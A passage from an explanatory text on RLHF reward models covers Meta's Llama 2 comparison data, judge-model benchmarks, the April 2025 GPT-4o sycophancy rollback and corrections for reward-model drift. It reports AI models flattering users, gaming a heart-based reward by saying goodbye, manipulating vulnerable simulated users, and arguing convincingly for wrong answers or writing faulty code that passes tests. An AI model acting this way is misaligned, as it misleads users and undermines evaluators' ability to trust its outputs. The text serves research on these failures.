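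Labellers can also repeat their old mistakes in new comparisons, as they did with the copied summaries in 2019. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their labellers only about 63 per cent of the time, and the labellers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work.

### Fourteen batches at Meta

Meta ran the cycle at a much larger scale for the chat version of its Llama 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 14 weekly batches of comparisons, growing from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last and totalling 1,418,091. Labellers wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two variants of the model, and recorded whether the chosen reply was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better.

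Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of outputs from its most recent models. It said it did this because reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution". The team produced five successive versions of the chat model, named RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, the best available reward model picked one, and the chat model learned to imitate it. After V4, Meta added PPO training on top of rejection sampling. Rejection sampling changes the policy more gently than PPO within a round, but every round starts from the newest model's answers, so the reward model still has to stay accurate as those answers change.

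Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. This might help because, in Anthropic's experiments, reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness ones, and vice versa. Meta's policy received the safety score as its reward if the prompt carried a warning tag or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test data, 89 per cent of the replies below that threshold were unsafe, but they made up only 55 per cent of all unsafe replies.

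The table shows how often each reward model picked the reply that the labeller preferred.

| Labeller's rating of the preferred reply | Helpfulness model on helpfulness data | Safety model on safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

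The bottom row is hard to interpret by itself because the share of near-ties rose sharply from batch to batch as the assistant improved. If half the test pairs are in the top row and half are near-ties, the helpfulness model's overall accuracy is 67.7 per cent. If near-ties rise to 80 per cent of the pairs, accuracy falls to 59.9 per cent, although the reward model hasn't changed. A developer who watches only the overall figure could wrongly conclude that the reward model has got worse when the test pairs have become harder to judge.

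The ratings also let Meta use information that the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ignores. For a comparison in which the labeller preferred A to B, its loss was

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) − m)))],

where the margin m is larger when the labeller's preference was stronger. In the worked example from the first section, A leads by 1.2 points and the loss is 0.26. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.60, so training pushes the scores further apart. The gain was small. Overall accuracy on helpfulness rose from 62.5 to 63.0 per cent, and larger margins drove the scores towards extremes, which Meta warned could disturb PPO.

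### Meta's checks for drift

Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch as a test set. It also scored its policies with a more general reward model, trained on public comparisons of other models' outputs, and saw no divergence from its main reward models, which the team suggested might be due to the repeated updates. In a separate test, three people rated each reply from 1 to 7, and the average reward scores rose with the ratings. Each labelling round also included replies from both the new version of the model and the previous one, so the labellers' choices would show whether the new version was worse.

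Even so, the reward models favoured the policies trained against them. In automatic comparisons with ChatGPT, the latest version won by more with Meta's own reward models as judges than with GPT-4, though its win rate was still above 60 per cent with GPT-4. Human judges, on a different set of about 4,000 prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter assistant 36 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 32.5 per cent, with ties in the other 31.5 per cent, which is close to an even result. Because the prompts differed, the gap between the automatic and human results is only suggestive, but it is a good reason not to use a reward model to evaluate the policy trained against it.

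### The contrast with InstructGPT

InstructGPT relied much less on new comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because it saved computing power and training a larger reward model could be unstable. The reward model's accuracy was 72.4 per cent, close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another. A separate group of labellers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed slightly more often, 77.3 per cent of the time.

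But most of the comparisons came from models trained only by imitation, so the accuracy figure is weak evidence of how well the reward model judged the final policy's answers. Anthropic's reward model was seven points less accurate on replies from the company's policies trained with reinforcement learning than on replies from its starting model, and InstructGPT's may have lost a similar amount. The higher overall accuracy of InstructGPT's reward model also doesn't show that it was better than Meta's, because the two companies' labellers judged different pairs.

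### The cost of a new round

Lambert puts a fairly small contract for human comparisons at about $500,000. It might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Developers often discard much of the early data while they work out the instructions with the labelling company, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that no final model used.

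Timing causes some of this waste. Labelling companies schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so a developer can't easily postpone the work if the new policy isn't ready. The developer may then be paying people to compare the outputs of a model it already distrusts.

The labour required grows quickly. If each comparison in Meta's last batch took two minutes, the batch needed about 8,300 hours, or more than 200 people working full time for a week. Computing was a smaller burden, at least in 2022, when reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2 per cent of the computing power that had gone into training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues saved labour by having most comparisons labelled by only one person each, which made it harder to see where people disagreed.

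*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) similarly describes repeated labelling and retraining as effective but expensive. Groups with less money have looked for substitutes. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a preference model on public comparisons and used it to label the outputs of each new policy. The labelled outputs therefore come from the current policy, but the labels reflect only what the preference model has already learned. If it favours long answers, the new labels will carry the same bias in every round.

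### Decisions in each round

The developer must first choose which outputs to label. Outputs from the newest policy show where the reward model may be failing, and pairing them with outputs from an older version shows whether the policy is improving. But if the two outputs in a pair are too similar, the labels are close to random. Meta tried to avoid this by using different model variants and varying the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. It also asked labellers to start with simple prompts and move to harder ones.

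Developers also have to decide whether to update the existing reward model or train a new one. Anthropic trained from scratch every time, as Ziegler's team had, and left continuous updating for later research. Developers have usually made only one pass through the comparisons to avoid overfitting, but this rule now looks too strict. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models for *RewardBench 2*, and eight of the eighteen best models they list were trained with two passes.

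Meta started its reward models from versions of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. Without it, a reward model might favour invented facts because it lacked the information to identify them as false. Malik and colleagues later found that training a policy with PPO gave much worse results when the reward model came from a different model family from the policy, even if that reward model scored highly on their benchmark. A developer who moves to a new base model should therefore probably rebuild the reward model too.

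Both companies kept all their old comparisons when they added new ones. Only 19 per cent of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Meta's batches kept growing, so the last three made up 45 per cent of its own data without any special weighting. Meta also added about 1.5 million public comparisons, found that they did no harm, and thought they might make the reward models harder to exploit.

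Meta found that discarding old data when training the policy could make it worse. V3 was trained only on the best answers from V2 and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta solved the problem by also training later versions on the best answers from earlier ones. A reward model trained only on recent comparisons could plausibly deteriorate in the same way, particularly at detecting faults that the current policy no longer shows.

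The hardest decision is when to collect more labels. Anthropic and Meta collected a new batch about every week. A developer who would rather wait for evidence could label a fresh sample of the current policy's outputs and compare the reward model's accuracy on it with its accuracy on older samples, separating clear preferences from near-ties. The samples would have to be large, because with 1,000 comparisons in each and an accuracy of around 70 per cent, the difference between two samples has a standard error of about two points, so a fall of three points could easily be chance. Anthropic's divided-data test needs no new labels, so it can run continuously between these samples, and a growing gap would be a reason to label sooner.

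### Where human comparisons remain in use

Developers' current practices are much harder to establish. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released all of its human comparisons and the methods used to collect them. He also writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The fullest recent public sets of human comparisons for released models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. Developers rarely describe their reward signals, but OpenAI described some of its own in 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users.

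Some published models were trained with alternatives to human comparisons. DeepSeek-V4 used a rubric, the set of written criteria described earlier. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open Tulu 3 models on about 270,000 comparisons that GPT-4o labelled, according to Malik and colleagues. These examples do not show how common either method is at the largest companies.

Automatic checks suit tasks where a program can recognise a correct result, for example by comparing a maths answer with a key, running tests on code, or verifying that every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g. Lambert says that, apart from comparisons, people's main remaining work is writing prompts and producing tasks at the limit of what models can do. So people may still decide what a model practises even where they no longer judge each answer.

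Each source of reward has its own weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward model trained on human comparisons reduces many different values to one score, which a policy can raise with a confident tone or attractive formatting. Rewards from an AI judge reflect the judge's biases. An automatic check scores only what it can verify, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning may earn as much as a correct proof.

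An answer key stays correct however much the policy changes. A reward model can become unreliable on the policy's new outputs, and so can a judge model with fixed weights. The developer can sometimes correct the judge by rewriting its criteria, which is much cheaper than buying 100,000 comparisons, but someone still has to read the new outputs to find what the criteria left out.

### Checking a judge model

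The simplest way to check a judge model against people is to give it pairs of responses that people have already compared. Meta did this with GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 chose the same response as the labellers in 58.6 per cent of Meta's helpfulness comparisons. The reward model, which unlike GPT-4 had been trained on that kind of data, did so in 63.2 per cent. Later judges are much stronger, but the same method works for any judge.

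RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI with colleagues elsewhere, is a broader test. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the judge or reward model has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. There are six kinds of task:

- Factuality tests whether it can spot false statements.
- Precise instruction following uses requests such as "Answer without the letter u".
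- Maths runs from school level to university level.
- Safety covers when to comply with a risky request and when to refuse.
- Focus tests whether an answer stays on the subject.
- Ties uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The scores should separate right from wrong answers by more than they separate one right answer from another, since otherwise a policy might learn to name only one colour.

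A judge model either sees all four answers and picks one, or rates each separately from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues report the result from whichever method works better. They found that judges often gave several answers the same rating, much as Ziegler's human labellers had.

The table shows one reward model and two judge models from mid-2025.

| Model | Type | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Focus |
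|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | Reward model | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 86.2 |

A small specialised reward model scored higher on average than two of the strongest general models of the time, though Gemini was well ahead on maths. Which type is better can therefore depend on the task.

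These scores also don't measure agreement with human preferences, because the labels mostly record which answer is correct or follows the instructions. Malik and colleagues chose this approach because preferences are subjective. About 70 per cent of the prompts came from real users, and people checked every example in the maths and safety sets. For factuality, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the labels, and people checked only a sample. The team dropped examples on which the two models disagreed, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored just 73.3 per cent on this set when tested as a judge. Asking it in a slightly different way apparently changed many of its verdicts.

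*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a benchmark that includes the preferences of people who chose between two chatbots' answers on a public website. For 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on this benchmark's human-preference test and on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. This is reassuring, but all 17 were ordinary reward models, so the result may not apply to judges that write out their reasoning.

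A good benchmark score does not guarantee a good policy, either. "How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF" found that among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. RewardBench 2 does better in one respect, since across 113 reward models its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers the models picked from 16 candidates. With PPO, however, its scores could identify bad reward models but couldn't rank the decent ones. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies if they came from the same model family as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts.

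Researchers still use the benchmark to develop judges. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gives judge models written guidance, refines it on 500 of the benchmark's examples and tests it on the other 1,263, leaving out the ties. It shuffles the four answers so that a judge can't do well by favouring one position, and averages the results of three attempts.

The benchmark's main limitation for a developer whose policy keeps changing is that its answers stay the same. They come from people and a fixed pool of 20 models, while the judge has to score whatever the current policy writes. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models tend to rank answers from their own model family higher than other reward models do. A judge built from the same model as the policy could share that bias, and a test on other models' answers might not reveal it. A developer who replaces human labellers with a judge model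 therefore still needs some fresh human comparisons of the policy's own outputs, which would reveal the bias.

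## ChatGPT, April 2025: a feedback signal that rewarded flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version flattered people. The model praised weak ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. According to OpenAI, one likely cause was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

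In 2019, hired labellers rewarded copied sentences that the researchers didn't want. In this case ChatGPT's own users gave the feedback, and they liked the update when OpenAI tested it on them.

### The release and the rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's fullest account. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

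The restored version was flattering too, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. That version dated from late March, and OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the March update had improved the model's maths, science and coding. The signal added in April therefore can't explain all of the flattery, unless OpenAI had already been using similar data.

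### How several reward signals combine

OpenAI rates each response during reinforcement learning with several reward signals. They cover whether the response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The company has not published its formula, but the simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum:

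R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …

Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The primary signal, with a weight of 1, gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6. A new thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.5 on the new signal, the totals are 1.10 and 1.05. The candid answer still scores higher, but the new signal has cut its lead from 0.40 to 0.05 without any change to the primary signal.

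Now suppose another change in the same update adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's score. Without the thumbs signal, the candid answer would still score higher, 1.0 to 0.7. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.15 to 1.10.

OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately and then merges them into one model. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check."

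A thumbs-up records that one user liked one response soon after reading it. The user often has no second answer to compare it with, may not know whether the response is correct, and doesn't have to press either button. OpenAI found the data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

### What the tests showed

Before the release, OpenAI scored the model on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but no test in the release process measured flattery.

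The company also ran an A/B test, in which a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, OpenAI released the update because the users in the test had liked it.

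An A/B test can also miss harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Such a small group would barely change the average rating, and if its members liked being manipulated, they would raise it.

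### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI didn't explain in either post how it turned a thumbs-up into a reward. It may have trained a reward model to predict thumbs, or used them in some other way. It also didn't disclose the weights, the number of ratings, what it did with responses that nobody rated, or what made up the primary signal. It didn't publish a test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that signal caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal conclusion, that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

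It is unclear how new the signal was. OpenAI's first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of training, but the second calls it an additional signal introduced by the update. Willison (2025), who blogs about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used this data this way before, since it had been collecting it for a couple of years.

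Meta described a similar system in much more detail in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It trained a reward model to predict whether a user of its chatbot would put a heart on a message, which happens to about one message in a thousand. It then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and a different weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

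| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. But people often leave a heart when a conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The policy with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, sometimes in every message. Comparing two replies at the same point in a conversation would probably have avoided this error, because both would have been equally close to the end.

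### Two gaps between the score and good judgement

A reward model can go wrong in two ways, which the earlier cases did not always separate. Let r be its score for an answer, h the feedback that people would give, and j the judgement they would reach with enough time, the relevant facts and some experience of the consequences. If all three are on the same scale, the total error is

r − j = (r − h) + (h − j).

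The prediction gap, r − h, is the reward model's error in predicting the feedback, as with the padded answer in the cooking example. The reflection gap, h − j, is the difference between the feedback and people's considered judgement.

Suppose the reward model scores a flattering answer at 0.9, users' feedback on it averages 0.8, and users would rate it 0.2 after careful thought. New thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the current policy's answers could lower the score to 0.8. That would remove the prediction gap of 0.1 but leave the reflection gap of 0.6, which would not shrink if ratings were collected in greater numbers or more often.

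Meta's prediction gap was small, since the policies that the reward model favoured did get more hearts. The unwanted goodbyes and lower helpfulness scores suggest a larger reflection gap. ChatGPT's update probably suffered mainly from a reflection gap too, because users in the A/B test liked it. However, OpenAI did not publish how accurate its reward signals were on the new model's answers, so a prediction gap may have contributed.

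A study that Stanford researchers published in *Science* in March 2026 shows how far users' approval of an AI can diverge from the quality of its advice. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), describes the experiment, which involved 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up, yet they trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again. In one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75 to 50 per cent.

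### Comparisons that favour agreement

Anthropic had found signs of the same problem in human comparisons two years before the ChatGPT update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned an answer with "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

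The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic collected for its 2022 assistant. They used GPT-4 to label how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that the labeller preferred an answer. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although labellers also favoured truthful answers.

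No single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points, but optimisation can magnify a small preference. A feature that gives an answer a 56 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a score lead of about 0.24. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the best possible policy would make answers with that feature about 120 times as probable relative to otherwise equal ones.

Training does not always increase agreement, however. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives mathematically when it does. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result, whether agreement rises or falls depends on the covariance between agreement and the learned reward among the original policy's answers. Suppose half of those answers endorse a user's false claim, with an average reward of 0.6, and the other half correct it, with an average of 0.4. The covariance is positive,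 at 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.05, so agreement becomes more common as training begins. If the corrections had the higher average, agreement would become rarer.

Sharma and colleagues' results were mixed. Two kinds of flattery became rarer when they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, but two kinds became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some flattery was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

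The team also wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a flattering reply above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering reply higher 45 per cent of the time. Human labellers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the team had picked each flattering reply from 4,096 candidates for its high score with another reward model. But the labellers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, whereas a ChatGPT user who presses the thumbs-up button may be rating a reply that flattered them.

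A larger study has since weakened the idea that people simply prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta examined three sets of human comparisons, including Anthropic's, and calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference in points |
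|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, from a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment, from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, this preference rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment it was −2.3 points. How much feedback favors flattery therefore seems to depend on who gives the feedback and what they think their task is. The study did not train policies on these data, so it did not measure how much flattery each dataset would produce.

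### Higher approval without better answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared human approval with correctness. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, then asked 35 people with reading experience and 10 students with programming experience to judge 250 questions per task. The judges had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

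For questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena comparisons. For programs, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
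|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they were not putting in less effort.

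However, the question-answering results have a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut passages of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. Wen's team told the critics that they had limited the information by design, because people often can't check a long source, but their paper doesn't mention this.

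Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They used the full passages, a newer policy and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or test the other two setups.

The original question-answering results are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. They do show that training can teach a policy to argue more persuasively when neither it nor the reward model has the information to identify the right answer. The programming result is less affected, because the shortening cut off only about a third of the problems. A limit on program length may still have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

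### Flattery in recent models

The *Science* study also measured how often 11 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, endorsed what users had done. Lee reports that people advising on the same situations endorsed the user's behaviour 39 per cent of the time, and that the models did so 49 percentage points more often. In about 2,000 cases where most readers of an online forum had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

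Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only agreement that was inappropriate given the facts. They tested 14 models, up to Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages, using a judge model that matched people's verdicts about 92 per cent of the time. The models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. Flattery at the level of the worst models is therefore avoidable, but the comparison doesn't show which training methods avoid it.

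Adding a one-paragraph profile that matched the user also raised the average agreement rate by about 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make flattery worse, although the profiles were synthetic. A release test that uses only anonymous prompts would underestimate the problem.

### Closing the reflection gap

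Expert judgement is the most obvious alternative to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the ChatGPT case gives it some support, since the people who knew the Model Spec best were the ones who felt uneasy. But experience alone is not enough, as Wen's experienced evaluators still accepted wrong answers under time pressure. Adding more experts under the same conditions may not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that shared conditions can bias all labellers in the same direction.

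OpenAI planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help if it meant asking people weeks later whether the advice had been good. Measuring how often they return would probably not help, because the flattering update did well on that measure and participants in the *Science* experiment wanted to use the flattering AI again. Han and colleagues found that Meta's users who gave more hearts were more likely to stay, so rewarding return visits may encourage much the same behaviour as rewarding hearts. They also warned that retention is much harder for a reward model to predict.

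Labellers can judge better if they have sources, tools or another model's criticism of the answer. Accuracy rose when Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages, which suggests that information matters a great deal, though their judge was a reward model and they also changed the policy. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs and write tests, but they still approved many faulty programs. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors.

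Written principles can change a reward model's scores without any new labels. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the conversation that Claude 2's reward model was scoring, the answers it picked were consistently less flattering. A judge that always preferred the truth did much better still. On the hardest misconceptions, about 25 per cent of the answers it picked as the best of 4,096 were flattering, against about 75 per cent for the ordinary reward model.

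The wording of the principles matters, especially if a judge model applies them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 desirable values that seemed likely to encourage flattery. The criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time when trained with criteria that emphasised these values, and 36.9 per cent when trained with criteria that emphasised their opposites. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

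Of the possible remedies, the ChatGPT case most directly supports an explicit release test for sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, but without a test, the experts had only their impression to weigh against favourable user data. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

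*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, recommends asking the same question while varying the user's stated position, and measuring agreement, correctness and calibration (whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy) separately. A test also needs to include true claims, because a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score if the test counted only agreement with false ones.

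## Correcting a reward model without new human labels, 2025 and 2026

Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, which few developers can afford to do. Several research groups have therefore tried to keep a reward model accurate using only the labels they already have. These methods can at best narrow the prediction gap, and they do not change the reflection gap between people's feedback and their considered judgement.

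### A good fit in the wrong place

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) assume that no reward model can match human preferences on every possible output. Training fits the model as closely as possible to the outputs in the labelled data, leaving larger errors on outputs unlike them. As the policy changes, it starts to produce those unfamiliar outputs, on which the reward model is less accurate.

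More labels on the original policy's outputs can't solve this. Let θ° be the parameters with the lowest loss on comparisons of the original policy's outputs, and θ\* the parameters with the lowest loss on comparisons of the current policy's outputs. Even unlimited old comparisons only bring the trained reward model closer to θ°, whose loss on the current outputs is at least as high as that of θ\*. Statisticians call such an estimate of θ\* inconsistent, because it settles on the wrong value however much data it gets.

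The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. If one did, it would be the best fit for both policies, and training on enough old comparisons would eventually find it.

### Weighting the old comparisons

The remedy, importance weighting, comes from statistics, where Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed it in 2000. Let π₁ be the policy that wrote the labelled answers and π the current policy. The developer wants the average loss over pairs of answers that π would write, which is the sum over all possible pairs of

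π(A|x) × π(B|x) × loss(A, B).

Multiplying and dividing each term by π₁(A|x) × π₁(B|x) leaves the sum unchanged and turns it into

π₁(A|x) × π₁(B|x) × w(A, B) × loss(A, B),

where w(A, B) = [π(A|x) × π(B|x)] / [π₁(A|x) × π₁(B|x)].

This is an average over the labelled pairs, which π₁ wrote, with each loss multiplied by a weight w. The chance that a labeller prefers A to B cancels from the numerator and denominator of w because people judge the answers without regard to which policy wrote them. To calculate the weights, the developer only needs the two policies' probabilities for the old answers.

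Suppose the original policy wrote short answers 90 per cent of the time and long ones 10 per cent, while the current policy writes 30 per cent short and 70 per cent long. The ratio is then 0.3/0.9, or one third, for a short answer and 0.7/0.1, or 7, for a long one. In every labelled pair, one answer contains an extra sentence. Labellers usually like it in short answers, where it supplies a missing step, and dislike it in long ones, where it is padding. The table leaves out pairs of one short and one long answer to keep the arithmetic simple.

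| Pair | Number among 10,000 labelled pairs | Labellers who prefer the extra sentence | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short answers | 8,100 | 75% | 1/9 | 900 |
| Two long answers | 100 | 25% | 49 | 4,900 |

This reward model can only add one fixed bonus for the extra sentence, so it cannot treat the two cases differently. Without weights, 74 per cent of the choices favour the sentence, and the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest with a bonus of log(0.744/0.256), or 1.07. A hundred times as many old comparisons would give the same bonus. With weights, the share falls to 33 per cent and the bonus becomes −0.72. New comparisons of the current policy's answers would, on average, give the same bonus as the weighted old ones, since 10,000 of them would include about 900 pairs of short answers and 4,900 pairs of long ones.

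The correction reduces the effective sample size, because 100 comparisons now carry 84 per cent of the total weight. By the usual formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, the 8,200 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 140. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's excess loss that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. For the same guarantee, a largest weight of 49 would therefore require about 2,400 times as many comparisons as a largest weight of 1.

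If the original policy had written long answers only 0.1 per cent of the time, 10,000 pairs would probably include no pair of long answers, and weighting can't make up for the missing labels. Language models give every possible answer some probability, so the ratio always exists, but it is only useful for answers that someone has labelled. In the first section's example, the policy had moved 20 nats from the reference model. A typical answer from such a policy was about 485 million times less likely under the original one, so a normal set of comparisons would contain almost nothing like it.

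### Tests on summaries and chat answers

The team first tried the exact weights on a toy problem in which each action is a pair of numbers and the reward model has one hidden layer of four units. With ordinary PPO, the true reward rose and then fell. When they retrained the reward model with these weights after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages.

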